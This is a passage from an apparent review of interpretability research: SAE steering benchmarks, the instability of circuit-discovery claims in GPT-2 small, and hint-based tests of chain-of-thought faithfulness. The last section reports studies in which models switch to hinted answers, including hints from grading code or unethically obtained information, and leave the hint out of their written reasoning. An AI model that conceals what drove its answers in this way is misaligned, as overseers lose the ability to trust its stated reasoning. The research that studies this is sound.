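| 0.001 | 0.373 | 79% | 0.415 | 93% |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 79% | 0.454 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 54% | 0.470 | 82% |

These figures are upper limits. At layer 20, the limit for 0.01 comes from the row above, since a stricter filter cannot keep more pairs. If the removed pairs at layer 20 had averaged 0.2 instead of 0, only 27% would have passed the strictest filter. The dip at 0.01 followed by a jump at 0.1 suggests that the layer-20 averages are noisy.

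The filter changes what the SAE score estimates, from how well SAEs steer towards concepts on the list to how well they steer towards those whose assigned feature has a strong effect on the output. The rival methods' averages still cover every concept. The concepts that pass the filter may be easier for all methods, because a concept that corresponds to a few specific words, such as hair, is easy to work into a text and easy for a judge to spot. Averaging the rivals' scores over only the concepts that pass would show whether they are easier.

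The filtered score is appropriate for someone who can choose what to steer towards, or who has another method for the concepts that were filtered out. It is misleading for someone who needs to steer towards one particular concept. If each removed concept counts as a failure and scores 0, filtering cannot raise the average, by the same arithmetic that produced the limits in the table.

*From Input to Output* (2026) avoids this problem by plotting the score against coverage, the share of pairs kept. It compares the output-score filter with a filter that uses a language model to judge each feature from descriptions of what activates it and what it does to the output. On 500 pairs from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the area under the curve was 30.5% higher with the language-model filter than with the output-score filter, and 23.2% higher than with no filter. These figures imply that the output-score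 filter did about 6% worse than no filter. Layer 20 is late in this smaller model, so there may have been little for the output-score filter to remove, as at layer 31 of the larger one.

### Choosing better features

Another team did find a clear benefit from the output score. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models and steered at a layer near the middle of each. Filtering features by output score raised the average by 71% to 80%, depending on the model. On Gemma 2 9B, the average rose from 0.142 to 0.255, a proportional gain similar to the one Arad and colleagues had found at the same layer.

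Wang and colleagues also propose their own filter, which measures how much amplifying a feature changes the model's confidence in its most likely next token. The 52.52% improvement they report over the output score is the difference between the two filters' percentage gains over unfiltered SAEs. The new filter scores 41%, 37% and 13% higher than the output-score filter on the three models, or about 30% on average. It did better in 12 of 15 combinations of model and SAE design. Some of that lead may come from selection, because they tested several groups of features for each SAE and kept whichever steered best.

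In the same study, SAEs with higher automated interpretability scores steered only slightly better (rank correlation 0.30), and after filtering the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. This undermines a common reason for steering with SAEs, that understandable features should also be good controls. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), features selected for having the largest statistical coefficients had steering effects about a hundred times smaller than those coefficients.

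Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels instead. They matched features to the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. On several sites, the SAEs then scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Adding the output score to their selection helped only modestly. Their comparison with LoRA has the same weakness as the filtered one, because LoRA was scored on AxBench's concepts. The new concepts appear to be easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. The approach did not work well on Llama 3.1 8B.

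Choosing the right strength is a separate problem, which *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) tries to make easier. For each feature, Khan and colleagues measured the smallest steering strength that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features whose directions lie close to many others needed less strength, with a rank correlation of −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and −0.29 at layer 20 of the 2B model, probably because steering along one direction also activates its neighbours. The correlation helps in deciding which features to try first, but it barely predicts the strength each one needs. At layer 36 of the larger model, 46% of the features did not reach the ten-point increase at any strength tested. The study did not measure side effects, and a feature that is easy to steer because it activates its neighbours may also be less precise.

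### Which comparison changed

AxBench ranked SAEs below DiffMean and ReFT-r1, two other methods that steer through activations. Filtered SAEs beat DiffMean at both layers but beat ReFT-r1 only at layer 31. Arad and colleagues call the layer 31 result the best score among representation-based methods, which is true only if LoReFT is excluded. LoReFT scores 0.764 and also edits activations. At layer 20, they report that the SAEs reach 90.7% of the best method's score, a figure that compares them with LoRA. The SAEs reach 87% of ReFT-r1's score.

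*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) provides more direct evidence by testing SAEs and rival methods on the same tasks. Liu, Wang and Zou used labelled examples to choose many SAE features, then combined them to change a text's sentiment, make it less toxic, or settle a conflict between what a model had learned and what its prompt said. Across two models and three tasks, the best of four SAE methods beat both a difference of average activations and a probe's direction in five of six cases. SAEs had more chances to win because only two rival methods were tested, and the tasks differ from AxBench's single concepts. Still, the general claim that SAEs steer worse than other activation-based methods no longer holds.

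Prompting still outperforms SAE steering. It scored about 1.07 at both layers, roughly twice as much as the filtered SAEs, and that gap is too large to attribute to the benchmark noise that affects comparisons between similar SAEs. Prompting also stayed ahead when Jørgensen and Hansen tested both methods on the same concepts. They consider the baseline somewhat unfair because developers train chat models to follow prompts, but this doesn't matter to someone who simply wants the concept in the output. Their SAEs came close to prompting on the concept rating alone, so the remaining gap was mostly in fluency and following the instruction, which fits their description of steering as controlled damage to the model.

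## Circuits found under thousands of analysis settings

Researchers overturned or narrowed the steering results by changing a few choices at a time. For circuits, Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices together in a preregistered multiverse analysis. Mahale concluded that what an analyst reports about a circuit depends so heavily on the settings that a company should not file it as evidence of how its system works. The paper includes enough counts to test this negative conclusion in the same way.

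### From a sentence to a circuit

The usual test sentence is "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". A competent model continues with "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). Most of them study it in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information between words, and one MLP, which processes each word position separately. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task, largely by hand.

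Automated circuit discovery usually searches the edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. A simple version of the search has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean sentence and record m, the raw score (logit) for "Mary" minus the one for "John".
2. Run it on a corrupted sentence, with three unrelated names and therefore no repeated name to exploit, and store all the activations.
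3. Go back to the clean sentence and ablate one edge, which means replacing what it carries with the value from the corrupted run. Record how much m changes, and repeat this for every edge.
4. Keep the edges that changed m the most, ablate all the others together, and check whether the remaining circuit still prefers "Mary".

The third step is slow, so many methods approximate it with a gradient:

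$$\Delta m_e \approx \big(a_e^{\text{corrupt}} - a_e^{\text{clean}}\big)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_e}$$

where a_e is the activation that edge e carries. Two forward runs and one backward run then give an estimate for every edge at once. The analyst still has to choose what to put in place of an activation, how to corrupt the sentence, what to measure, and how many edges to keep.

### Unstable scores and unstable circuits

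A circuit's faithfulness score is usually the percentage of the full model's value of m that the circuit recovers on its own. Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with other reasonable ablations and got scores from below 0% to above 100%. They also compared seven published circuit studies and found that no two used the same ablation method.

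Even the order of averaging changed the result. Suppose the full model's m is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's m is 3 and 0.5 on the same prompts. Averaging each m over the prompts and then dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%.

Some of these choices change what the analysis measures. Replacing activations with zeros also deletes the information that the next word should be a name, whereas replacing them with their average over similar sentences preserves it. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny model compiled from a known program. One edge in the model carries only word positions, which are the same for every input. That edge belongs to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not when the replacement comes from another input. The correct circuit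 for a set of prompts is therefore undefined until the researcher specifies the ablation.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) distinguishes two reasons why analysts might find different circuits. First, several circuits may explain the behaviour equally well, so that even unlimited data could not single one out. Méloux and others had already shown that this happens in very small networks. Second, the estimate may be noisy because the analyst uses a limited sample of prompts and an approximate score. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was typically about half the mean. With the gradient approximation, it often exceeded the mean.

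Méloux and colleagues compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 when they redrew the prompts at random from the same dataset. Changes of method could have a larger effect. On a task about which years come after a given year, two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges in a small Llama model, with an index of 0.086, which implies three shared edges. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the index would have been only 10/28, or 0.36. A low value can therefore mean that the circuits differ in size as well as in which edges they contain.

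Part of this variation may be avoidable or harmless. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a different way to score edges, which made circuits from different samples overlap at least as much as before. They also show that the most extreme faithfulness scores on single prompts come mainly from dividing by a number close to zero, as in the 500% above. But in one of their tests on GPT-2 small, two groups of differently worded sentence templates for the same grammatical task had circuits with almost no overlap. If the model really handles the templates differently, each circuit is correct for its own group of templates.

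### 15,840 specifications

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of those systems. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and the same software would file compatible statements. The grid took every option from a published implementation:

- seven objectives for scoring edges;
- seven ways to ablate, five of which can use any of four kinds of corrupted prompt, which makes 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations;
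- two wordings of the prompts and five random seeds, which determine the sample of prompts;
- four metrics for evaluating the circuit and three thresholds for deciding how large it should be.

This gives 7 × 22 × 2 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 18,480 specifications. One of the seven objectives crashed every time because of an error in the software library, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, and the other 7,561 each produced a circuit.

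A fixed program then converted each circuit into a claim with two parts: which layers dominate the circuit, and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed, based on how many components it touches. These are the published counts:

| Dominant layers | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 477 | 36 | 3,107 | 3,620 |
| Middle | 269 | 283 | 90 | 642 |
| Late | 2,153 | 657 | 489 | 3,299 |
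| Total | 2,899 | 976 | 3,686 | 7,561 |

The modal share is the fraction of specifications that yield the most common claim, here 3,107/7,561, or 41.1%. The flip rate F, the chance that two random specifications disagree, follows from the same counts. If n_c specifications yield claim c and there are N in total, then

$$F = 1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)} = 1-\frac{15{,}341{,}442}{57{,}161{,}160} = 0.732$$

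Two random specifications therefore agree 26.8% of the time. In 16.9% of all pairs both give "early, distributed", in 8.1% both give "late, sparse", and the other seven claims account for the remaining 1.9%. The flip rate would be highest, at about 0.89, if all nine claims were equally common.

Before the main run, Mahale decided that the claims would count as unstable if the flip rate exceeded 20%. The study also proposes a criterion for filing, that the modal share be at least 1 − α for some tolerance α. The most lenient tolerance, 0.20, requires at least 80% of specifications to agree. The result fails both tests by a wide margin. Mahale also tried five other versions of the claim, some coarser and some finer. Even the coarsest, which has only two possible answers, had a modal share of 73%.

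### Which choices change the claim

Mahale next calculated the flip rate among specifications that share one choice:

| Choice held fixed | Remaining flip rate | Reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% | 13.8 |
| Ablation method | 70.1% | 3.0 |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% | 3.0 |
| Threshold | 70.7% | 2.5 |
| Kind of corrupted prompt | 70.9% | 2.2 |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% | 0.8 |
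| Random seed | 73.1% | 0.1 |

The metric matters most, and the seed hardly matters. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, also found similar circuits across seeds, with average Jaccard indices of 0.80 to 0.92 for circuits of whole components in several model families. Someone who checked robustness only by changing the seed would conclude that circuits are stable.

Circuit size depends on different choices. Mahale attributes 78.8% of the variance in log circuit size to the interaction between the ablation method and the kind of corrupted prompt, and only 0.7% to the metric. Mahale infers that regulators who looked at the circuits themselves would standardize the ablation method, which would barely improve agreement between filings.

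That inference goes too far, because an interaction means that the effect of each choice depends on the other. Suppose that method A finds 10 edges with one kind of corruption and 10,000 with another, while method B does the opposite. Fixing only one of these choices still leaves circuits of both sizes, but fixing both removes the variation. The table fixes one choice at a time, so it cannot show how much agreement fixing both would produce. It could be considerable, because circuit size explains much of the disagreement.

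### Comparing circuits of the same size

The selected circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, nearly a third of the network. This variation explains much of the study's finding that the median pair of circuits shares only 4% of its combined edges (the Jaccard index). If one circuit is at least 25 times as large as another, their Jaccard index cannot exceed 4%. Based on the published sizes, 47% of all pairs differ by at least that much.

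Circuit size also distorts the apparent conflict between the two most common claims, one attributing the behaviour to early layers and the other to late layers. The 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges all produced the same claim within each size, and judging by the counts, that claim was almost certainly "early, distributed" at both sizes. If so, these circuits make up 87% of the "early, distributed" group. Without them, "late, sparse" becomes the most common claim. The two claims can also be compatible, because early layers can dominate a circuit of thousands of edges while the ten most important edges lie in late layers.

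Mahale also drew random circuits of the same sizes and converted them into claims. Over the whole pool, the discovered circuits had a higher flip rate than the random ones, 73.2% against 67.7%, which suggests that circuit discovery is worse than picking edges at random. The comparison reverses when only circuits of equal size are compared: 27.5% for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones. Mahale reports both results and rejects the first as an artefact of size. The results for each size show that the reversal is not uniform either:

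| Edges | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Discovered circuits are more stable up to 200 edges, and random ones are more stable from 500 to 2,000. The random circuits' stability there is trivial, since 1,000 random edges touch every component and can produce only one claim. The averages of 27.5% for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones weight each size by its number of pairs, so circuits of 10 and 10,000 edges account for 89% of the weight. If each size counts equally, the averages become 38.6% and 35.6%, and the ranking reverses again. The safer claim is that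 discovery produces more consistent results than chance when it keeps 200 edges or fewer.

The verdict that the claims are too unstable to file is more robust. Mahale removed the size class from the claim, leaving only the dominant layers, and compared circuits of equal size. The flip rate was 27.1% (95% interval 25.5% to 28.6%), still above the 20% threshold. It is low partly because it includes the largest circuits, whose claims never differ. The average flip rate over sizes up to 2,000 edges, calculated from the claims in the table, is 45%.

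With a flip rate of 27%, a claim could still pass the filing criterion, which requires a modal share of 80%. The squared shares of all the claims add up to about 1 − F, where F is the flip rate, so the modal share can be at most about √(1 − F), or 85% here. When calculated separately for each circuit size, this limit is 74% at 10 edges and no more than 76% from 50 to 2,000 edges. Among circuits with fewer than 5,000 edges, only those with 20 edges could reach 80%, and then just barely. Circuits of 5,000 edges or more pass with a share of 100%, but so do random circuits of that size. The criterion measures only agreement, so a claim can pass it without containing any information about the model.

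The 73% figure applies if analysts are free to follow their own procedures. They do not choose the circuit's size directly in this grid, but it follows from their other choices, so their disagreements about size are real. If a regulator prescribes the number of edges, 27% is closer to what would happen.

### Discards, weights and the rule for making claims

More than half of the specifications, 52.3%, produced no circuit that met the threshold. The losses were very uneven:

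| Metric | What it measures | Discarded | Share of the remaining pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | How much the behaviour suffers without the circuit | 0.3% | 52% |
| KL divergence | How far the circuit's output probabilities depart from the model's | 63% | 19% |
| Logit difference | How much of the preference for the right name survives | 68% | 17% |
| Sufficiency | How well the circuit does the task on its own | 78% | 12% |

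The grid gave each metric a quarter of the specifications, but the results mostly describe circuits selected by comprehensiveness. Even for the 59.4% figure, which holds the metric fixed, 77% of the pairs come from comprehensiveness. Mahale disclosed this imbalance before locking the plan, which rules out discarding results after seeing them but doesn't make the pool representative.

The counts allow a worst-case check. If all 8,279 discarded specifications had produced the most common claim, its share would have risen to 72%. Making the same assumption about the 2,640 specifications that crashed as well would raise it to 76%. The rows below, except the first and last, are calculated from the published counts.

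| Version of the analysis | Flip rate | Modal share |
|---|---|---|
| As preregistered | 73% | 41% |
| "No circuit found" counts as a tenth outcome | 67% | 52% |
| All discarded specifications yield the most common claim | 46% | 72% |
| The crashed specifications yield it too | 41% | 76% |
| Circuits of 5,000 edges or more are left out | 75% | 44% |
| The claim names only the dominant layers | 57% | 48% |

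None of these versions reaches 80%, so the verdict on filing doesn't depend on how one treats the missing results. Most negative results in interpretability lack this robustness.

Weighting is harder to assess, because Mahale counts every surviving specification equally, although analysts use some combinations more often than others. Specifications that use KL divergence or logit difference, the metrics in several well-known circuit studies, make up just 36% of the pool. Mahale also calls the flip rate a lower bound because the software lacked some defensible ablation methods. This is a mistake, because including those methods would lower the flip rate if they mostly produced the common claims.

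The rule that converts circuits into claims is another analyst choice. Mahale fixed it in advance and didn't use a language model for the conversion, since that would have added variation. Moving the boundaries between size classes changed the flip rate only slightly, to between 70% and 77%. But all these versions of the rule describe a circuit's location or size, and interpretability researchers usually want to know what a circuit does. For IOI, Wu and colleagues summarize the algorithm as finding the names, removing the duplicates and outputting the rest. Two analysts with quite different circuits might both arrive at that description. Mahale's results are evidence against filing claims about location and size, but a separate test would be needed to show whether functional descriptions are stable.

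### Different circuits that do the same job

Disagreement about which edges belong in a circuit would matter less if the circuits were interchangeable. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched GPT-2 for IOI circuits that overlapped as little as possible. It found two, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both solved the task with 100% accuracy and shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. The paper describes this overlap as close to chance, but two random circuits of these sizes would share only about 46 edges.

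Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) call this pattern "phantom specialization" in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using prompts made of rarer or more common words. The circuits looked specialized for word frequency. Yet edges found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and in the four larger models a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. This is also a null result, and it is carefully supported. Makou and colleagues report the smallest advantage they could have detected (0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model), and their tests did detect the difference in small networks that used two different mechanisms.

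Mahale's reply is to measure whether the circuits in the multiverse get the same examples right. Two circuits agreed on 60.3% of examples on average. Some of that agreement is coincidence, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the circuits' successes were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance. Here it was 0.015, and it stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

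That is correct for this pool as a whole, but it only partly answers the objection. Average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% as circuits grew. If scoring an example means comparing the right name with the wrong one, as is common for this task, 51% is about chance. Circuits that perform at chance will have a kappa near zero, but they are poor evidence about whether good circuits can substitute for one another. Small circuits can be more accurate than this. Chen and colleagues found a three-edge circuit that was right 86.7% of the time. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time and make unrelated mistakes also have a kappa of zero, although they agree on 90.5% of examples and are interchangeable for most purposes.

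The most serious remaining doubt about the verdict is whether the small circuits belong in the multiverse, given their low accuracy. Under Del Giudice and Gangestad's criteria, a specification that selects a circuit unable to do the task is an inferior option, not an equivalent one. Repeating the analysis with a minimum accuracy for every circuit would show how much of the disagreement comes from circuits that an analyst would not want to report.

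Even if the circuits were interchangeable, it would still be unsafe to claim that a behaviour happens in a particular place. Two of the IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found differ sharply in how their edges are spread over the layers, so two analysts could each describe a working circuit accurately and still disagree about where the behaviour happens. As in the dispute over attention weights, an explanation need not be unique to be valid, but naming the location of a behaviour implies that there is only one.

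Analysts could instead report what the circuits have in common. Chen and colleagues produced 20 IOI circuits that together used 7,382 edges, only 11 of which appeared in every circuit. That is an overlap of 0.15% by the usual measure, but those 11 edges alone solved the task more than 90% of the time. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) applies this idea by pruning one network under many settings and keeping only the edges that survive all of them. However, Parekh varied only the pruning thresholds, which were among the less influential choices in Mahale's grid. Shared edges aren't necessarily indispensable either, because Chen and colleagues could avoid the three most important edges by searching separately for each order of the names.

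All of Mahale's figures come from GPT-2 small and the IOI task. By August 2026 Mahale had registered a smaller replication on Pythia-160m but had not yet run it. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found evidence that several circuits can coexist in newer models. Yavuz tested small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Replacing the activations of 12 selected neurons changed the answer to the intermediate one ("France") in 28 cases, and in 17 of these, two non-overlapping groups of neurons could each do it alone. That makes disagreement between analysts plausible in other models, but it doesn't show how often their claims would differ.

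## Whether written reasoning is faithful

It is hard to establish whether a chain of thought reflects what produced the model's answer, even though the explanation is already in words and so seems easier to check than a circuit. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that there is no gold-standard measure, because researchers have no record of the model's underlying reasoning to compare the text with. All existing measures are proxies. In the best-known one, researchers plant an influence in the prompt and look for it in the written reasoning.

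### The hint test

The researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, records the answer, and asks again with a hint that points to a different, wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The researcher keeps only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, since the hint presumably caused the switch, and checks whether the written reasoning cites the hint as a reason for the answer. The faithfulness rate is the share of these cases in which it does.

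*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reported that when models used a hint to reach an answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Newer models have since replaced both, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but they did a lot to spread the view that models hide their reasons.

A model that switches to the hinted answer may not have relied on the hint. Any change to a prompt can alter an answer that the model was unsure of, and some of the new answers will match the hint by chance. In such cases, reasoning that leaves out the hint would be accurate.

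### Three classifiers, one set of answers

Someone also has to decide what counts as admitting the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested how much this decision matters. Twelve open-weight models answered 498 questions with five kinds of hint: another person's opinion (sycophancy), the model's own supposed earlier answer (consistency), an answer in the question's metadata, an answer in grading code, and information obtained unethically. That makes about 30,000 hinted prompts. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and Young ran three classifiers on all of them:

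- a list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested";
- the same patterns, followed by a majority vote of three language models on every case that the patterns missed;
- Claude Sonnet 4, as a judge of whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

The table gives the percentage of switched cases that each classifier counted as faithful, for six of the models and for all twelve together:

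| Model | Switched cases | Patterns | Patterns and panel | Sonnet judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 899 | 94.4 | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 997 | 66.5 | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,193 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,308 | 97.5 | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 982 | 55.1 | 66.5 | 56.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 612 | 26.5 | 37.1 | 39.7 |
| All twelve | 10,276 | 74.4 | 82.6 | 69.7 |

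DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness score on the same answers is 94.8% or 74.8%, depending on how faithfulness is measured. The choice of measure also changes the rankings. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve models according to the patterns and panel but seventh according to the Sonnet judge, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third.

The 74.4% figure for the patterns alone is doubtful, because the rates Young gives for each kind of hint average 81.9% when weighted by the number of cases. The other two classifiers' figures are consistent, so the comparison between those two is more reliable.

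DeepSeek-R1's two new scores don't show that the old 39% was wrong, because Chen, Benton and colleagues used a different prompt, model version and classifier. Their classifier was also based on a Sonnet model, but its rate is 36 points below that of Young's Sonnet judge, and the data don't show how much of this gap comes from the classifier. The mix of hints also matters, and Young's comparison leaves out a kind that models rarely mention, the visual marks that earlier tests put next to the hinted answer.

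### Mention and reliance

The disagreement between the two main classifiers depends heavily on the kind of hint:

| Hint | Cases | Patterns and panel | Sonnet judge | Only patterns and panel say "faithful" | Only Sonnet says "faithful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 |
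| Grading code | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 |
| Unethical information | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 |

In Young's example of a sycophancy case, a model writes that the professor suggested B, then analyzes the chemistry and reports that it also arrives at B. The patterns test whether the text mentions the professor's hint, so they count this reasoning as faithful. The Sonnet judge tests whether the model acknowledges relying on the hint, and it counts the reasoning as unfaithful because the text presents the answer as the result of independent analysis.

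The sycophancy counts fit this explanation well, since the two classifiers rank the cases in almost the same order but use different thresholds. The patterns and panel accepted all but two of the 1,097 cases that the Sonnet judge accepted. If the verdicts had been unrelated, the patterns and panel would have rejected about 30 of those cases. Cohen's kappa is only 0.06, but it could not have exceeded 0.064, because the patterns and panel accepted 97% of all cases and the Sonnet judge accepted 54%.

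That is less true of the metadata hints, where the Sonnet judge was the more generous classifier. In Young's example, a model writes that answer D seems most consistent with the "expected format", and the judge takes this as an implicit reference to the metadata. The judge could just as well be mistaken. Young argues that the classifiers differ because they measure different constructs, not because of measurement error, but the study has no human labels to separate the two explanations, so Young's is well supported only for sycophancy.

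The better definition depends on the purpose. The chemistry example is in the dataset only because the model changed its answer after seeing the hint, so the model's claim to have reached B independently is probably untrue. The Sonnet judge's definition therefore suits readers who want a true explanation, but the mention is enough for those who only need a warning that the prompt included a professor's opinion. Neither classifier can establish whether the model relied on the hint, because both work only from the text.

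### What survives a change of classifier

Both main classifiers found no acknowledgement in 1,069 of the cases, or 10.4%. Some of these switches may be due to chance, and the panel saw at most 4,000 characters of each model's reasoning, so it could have missed a later acknowledgement. These problems are unlikely to explain all 1,069 cases, and every model had some unacknowledged switches under every classifier. The results therefore still support the claim that models sometimes leave out what influenced their answers.

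A single faithfulness rate depends on the mix of hints, even when the classifier is fixed. This dataset has five times as many switches after unethical-information hints as after consistency hints. If each kind of hint counted equally, the Sonnet judge's overall rate would fall from 69.7% to 63.3%.

The ranking of models also depends on the classifier. The rank correlation between the two main classifiers is 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.90. The top and bottom of the ranking are more stable than the middle. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale is first or second under all three classifiers, and Seed-1.6-Flash is always last.

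But even Seed-1.6-Flash's last place depends on dropping the cases in which the model did not switch its answer. Each model answered 2,490 hinted prompts, assuming that no runs failed. Qwen3.5-27B switched on 53% of them and Seed-1.6-Flash on 25%. By the Sonnet judge's verdicts, Qwen3.5-27B switched without acknowledging the hint about 415 times and Seed-1.6-Flash about 369 times, even though Qwen3.5-27B had a much better faithfulness rate. The share of all hinted prompts that led to an unacknowledged switch is more useful to someone who wants to know how often a stray hint will change an answer without any sign of it in the reasoning.

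*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the companion study that supplied the data, concludes that faithfulness varies with a model's architecture, its training and the kind of hint. The classifier comparison makes the differences between architectures and training methods harder to interpret, because a classifier may work better on one model's writing style than on another's.

### Scoring only the correct answers

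Some studies select cases by whether the model's answer was correct. A hint test with wrong hints can't do this, since every switched answer is wrong, but tests that change a step of the reasoning can. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, worked out the effect. Let A be 1 if a case passes the faithfulness test and 0 otherwise, and let C be 1 if the model's original answer was correct. The rate among correct answers then differs from the rate among all answers by

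$$\Delta = P(A=1 \mid C=1) - P(A=1) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A,C)}{P(C=1)}$$

The selection leaves the rate unbiased only if passing the test is uncorrelated with answering correctly. If correct answers pass more often, the rate among the selected answers is too high.

The size of the error differs between models, so the selection can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two models with invented results answer 100 questions each:

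| | Faithful cases | Of these, correct | Unfaithful cases | Of these, correct | Faithful, all answers | Faithful, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 50% | 40 of 50, or 80% |
| Model B | 70 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 70% | 30 of 50, or 60% |

Model A is less faithful than Model B overall, but its unfaithful reasoning mostly comes with wrong answers, which the analyst excludes by keeping only correct ones. Model B often reaches the right answer by a shortcut that its reasoning doesn't mention, so its unfaithful cases stay in the sample. Both models are equally accurate, so comparing their accuracy would not reveal this selection bias.

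Pan and Pan produced such a reversal only in a simulation, where rates of 45% and 70% became 50.4% and 30.8%. The reversal depends on models using shortcuts, and they detected no shortcuts in their main experiments with real models. They did find a shift in the rates. GLM-5.3 passed their test on 507 of 1,000 arithmetic puzzles (50.7%), but on 299 of the 515 it had originally solved (58.1%), a gap of 7.4 points. The gap was positive for all four models that made any errors, and statistically significant for two.

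The test is an odd measure of faithfulness, though. It changes an intermediate value in the puzzle, gives the model the result as a fresh problem without its earlier reasoning, and counts a correct answer as a pass. A model that reasons openly but is bad at arithmetic would fail, and models that solve a puzzle unsurprisingly tend to solve a slightly altered version of it. The formula holds for any test, but the 7.4 points may be a poor guide to the size of the gap in other faithfulness tests.

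Pan and Pan recommend scoring all the cases whenever the test allows it. They also looked at which cases 18 earlier papers had scored, and found that the papers had used several different rules to choose them. Arcuschin and colleagues, for example, used only correct answers in one analysis and all retained pairs of questions in another, so a single label such as "filtered" would not describe their whole paper.

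### Reasoning that never names the hint

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test itself. A written explanation always leaves something out because it has to compress a computation spread over many parts of the network, so reasoning that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful.

They first reproduced the usual negative result. On three question sets, three small models from the Llama and Gemma families failed to acknowledge the hint in at least 80% of switched cases, and in nearly all of them when the hint was in metadata or a visual mark. They then put the failed cases through two other tests:

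- In the filler test, they replaced the entire reasoning with an ellipsis. If the answer changed, the reasoning had mattered. In many settings more than 20% of the cases passed, and in one setting 60% did.
- In the unlearning test, they trained the model to forget one written step at a time. If forgetting any step changed the answer that the model gave without reasoning, they counted the reasoning as faithful. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the cases they could test passed.

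The unlearning and filler tests confirm each other less than it may seem. The unlearning test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without its reasoning. These are nearly the same cases that fail the filler test, because replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis is hardly different from removing it. The two tests therefore mostly count different cases as faithful. The unlearning test is also lenient, because an explanation passes if any one of its steps does, and longer explanations have more steps.

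To separate incompleteness from unfaithfulness, Zaman and Srivastava drew 128 samples of reasoning for each question. If n of the samples switch to the hinted answer and c of those acknowledge the hint, the probability that at least one of k randomly chosen switched samples acknowledges it is

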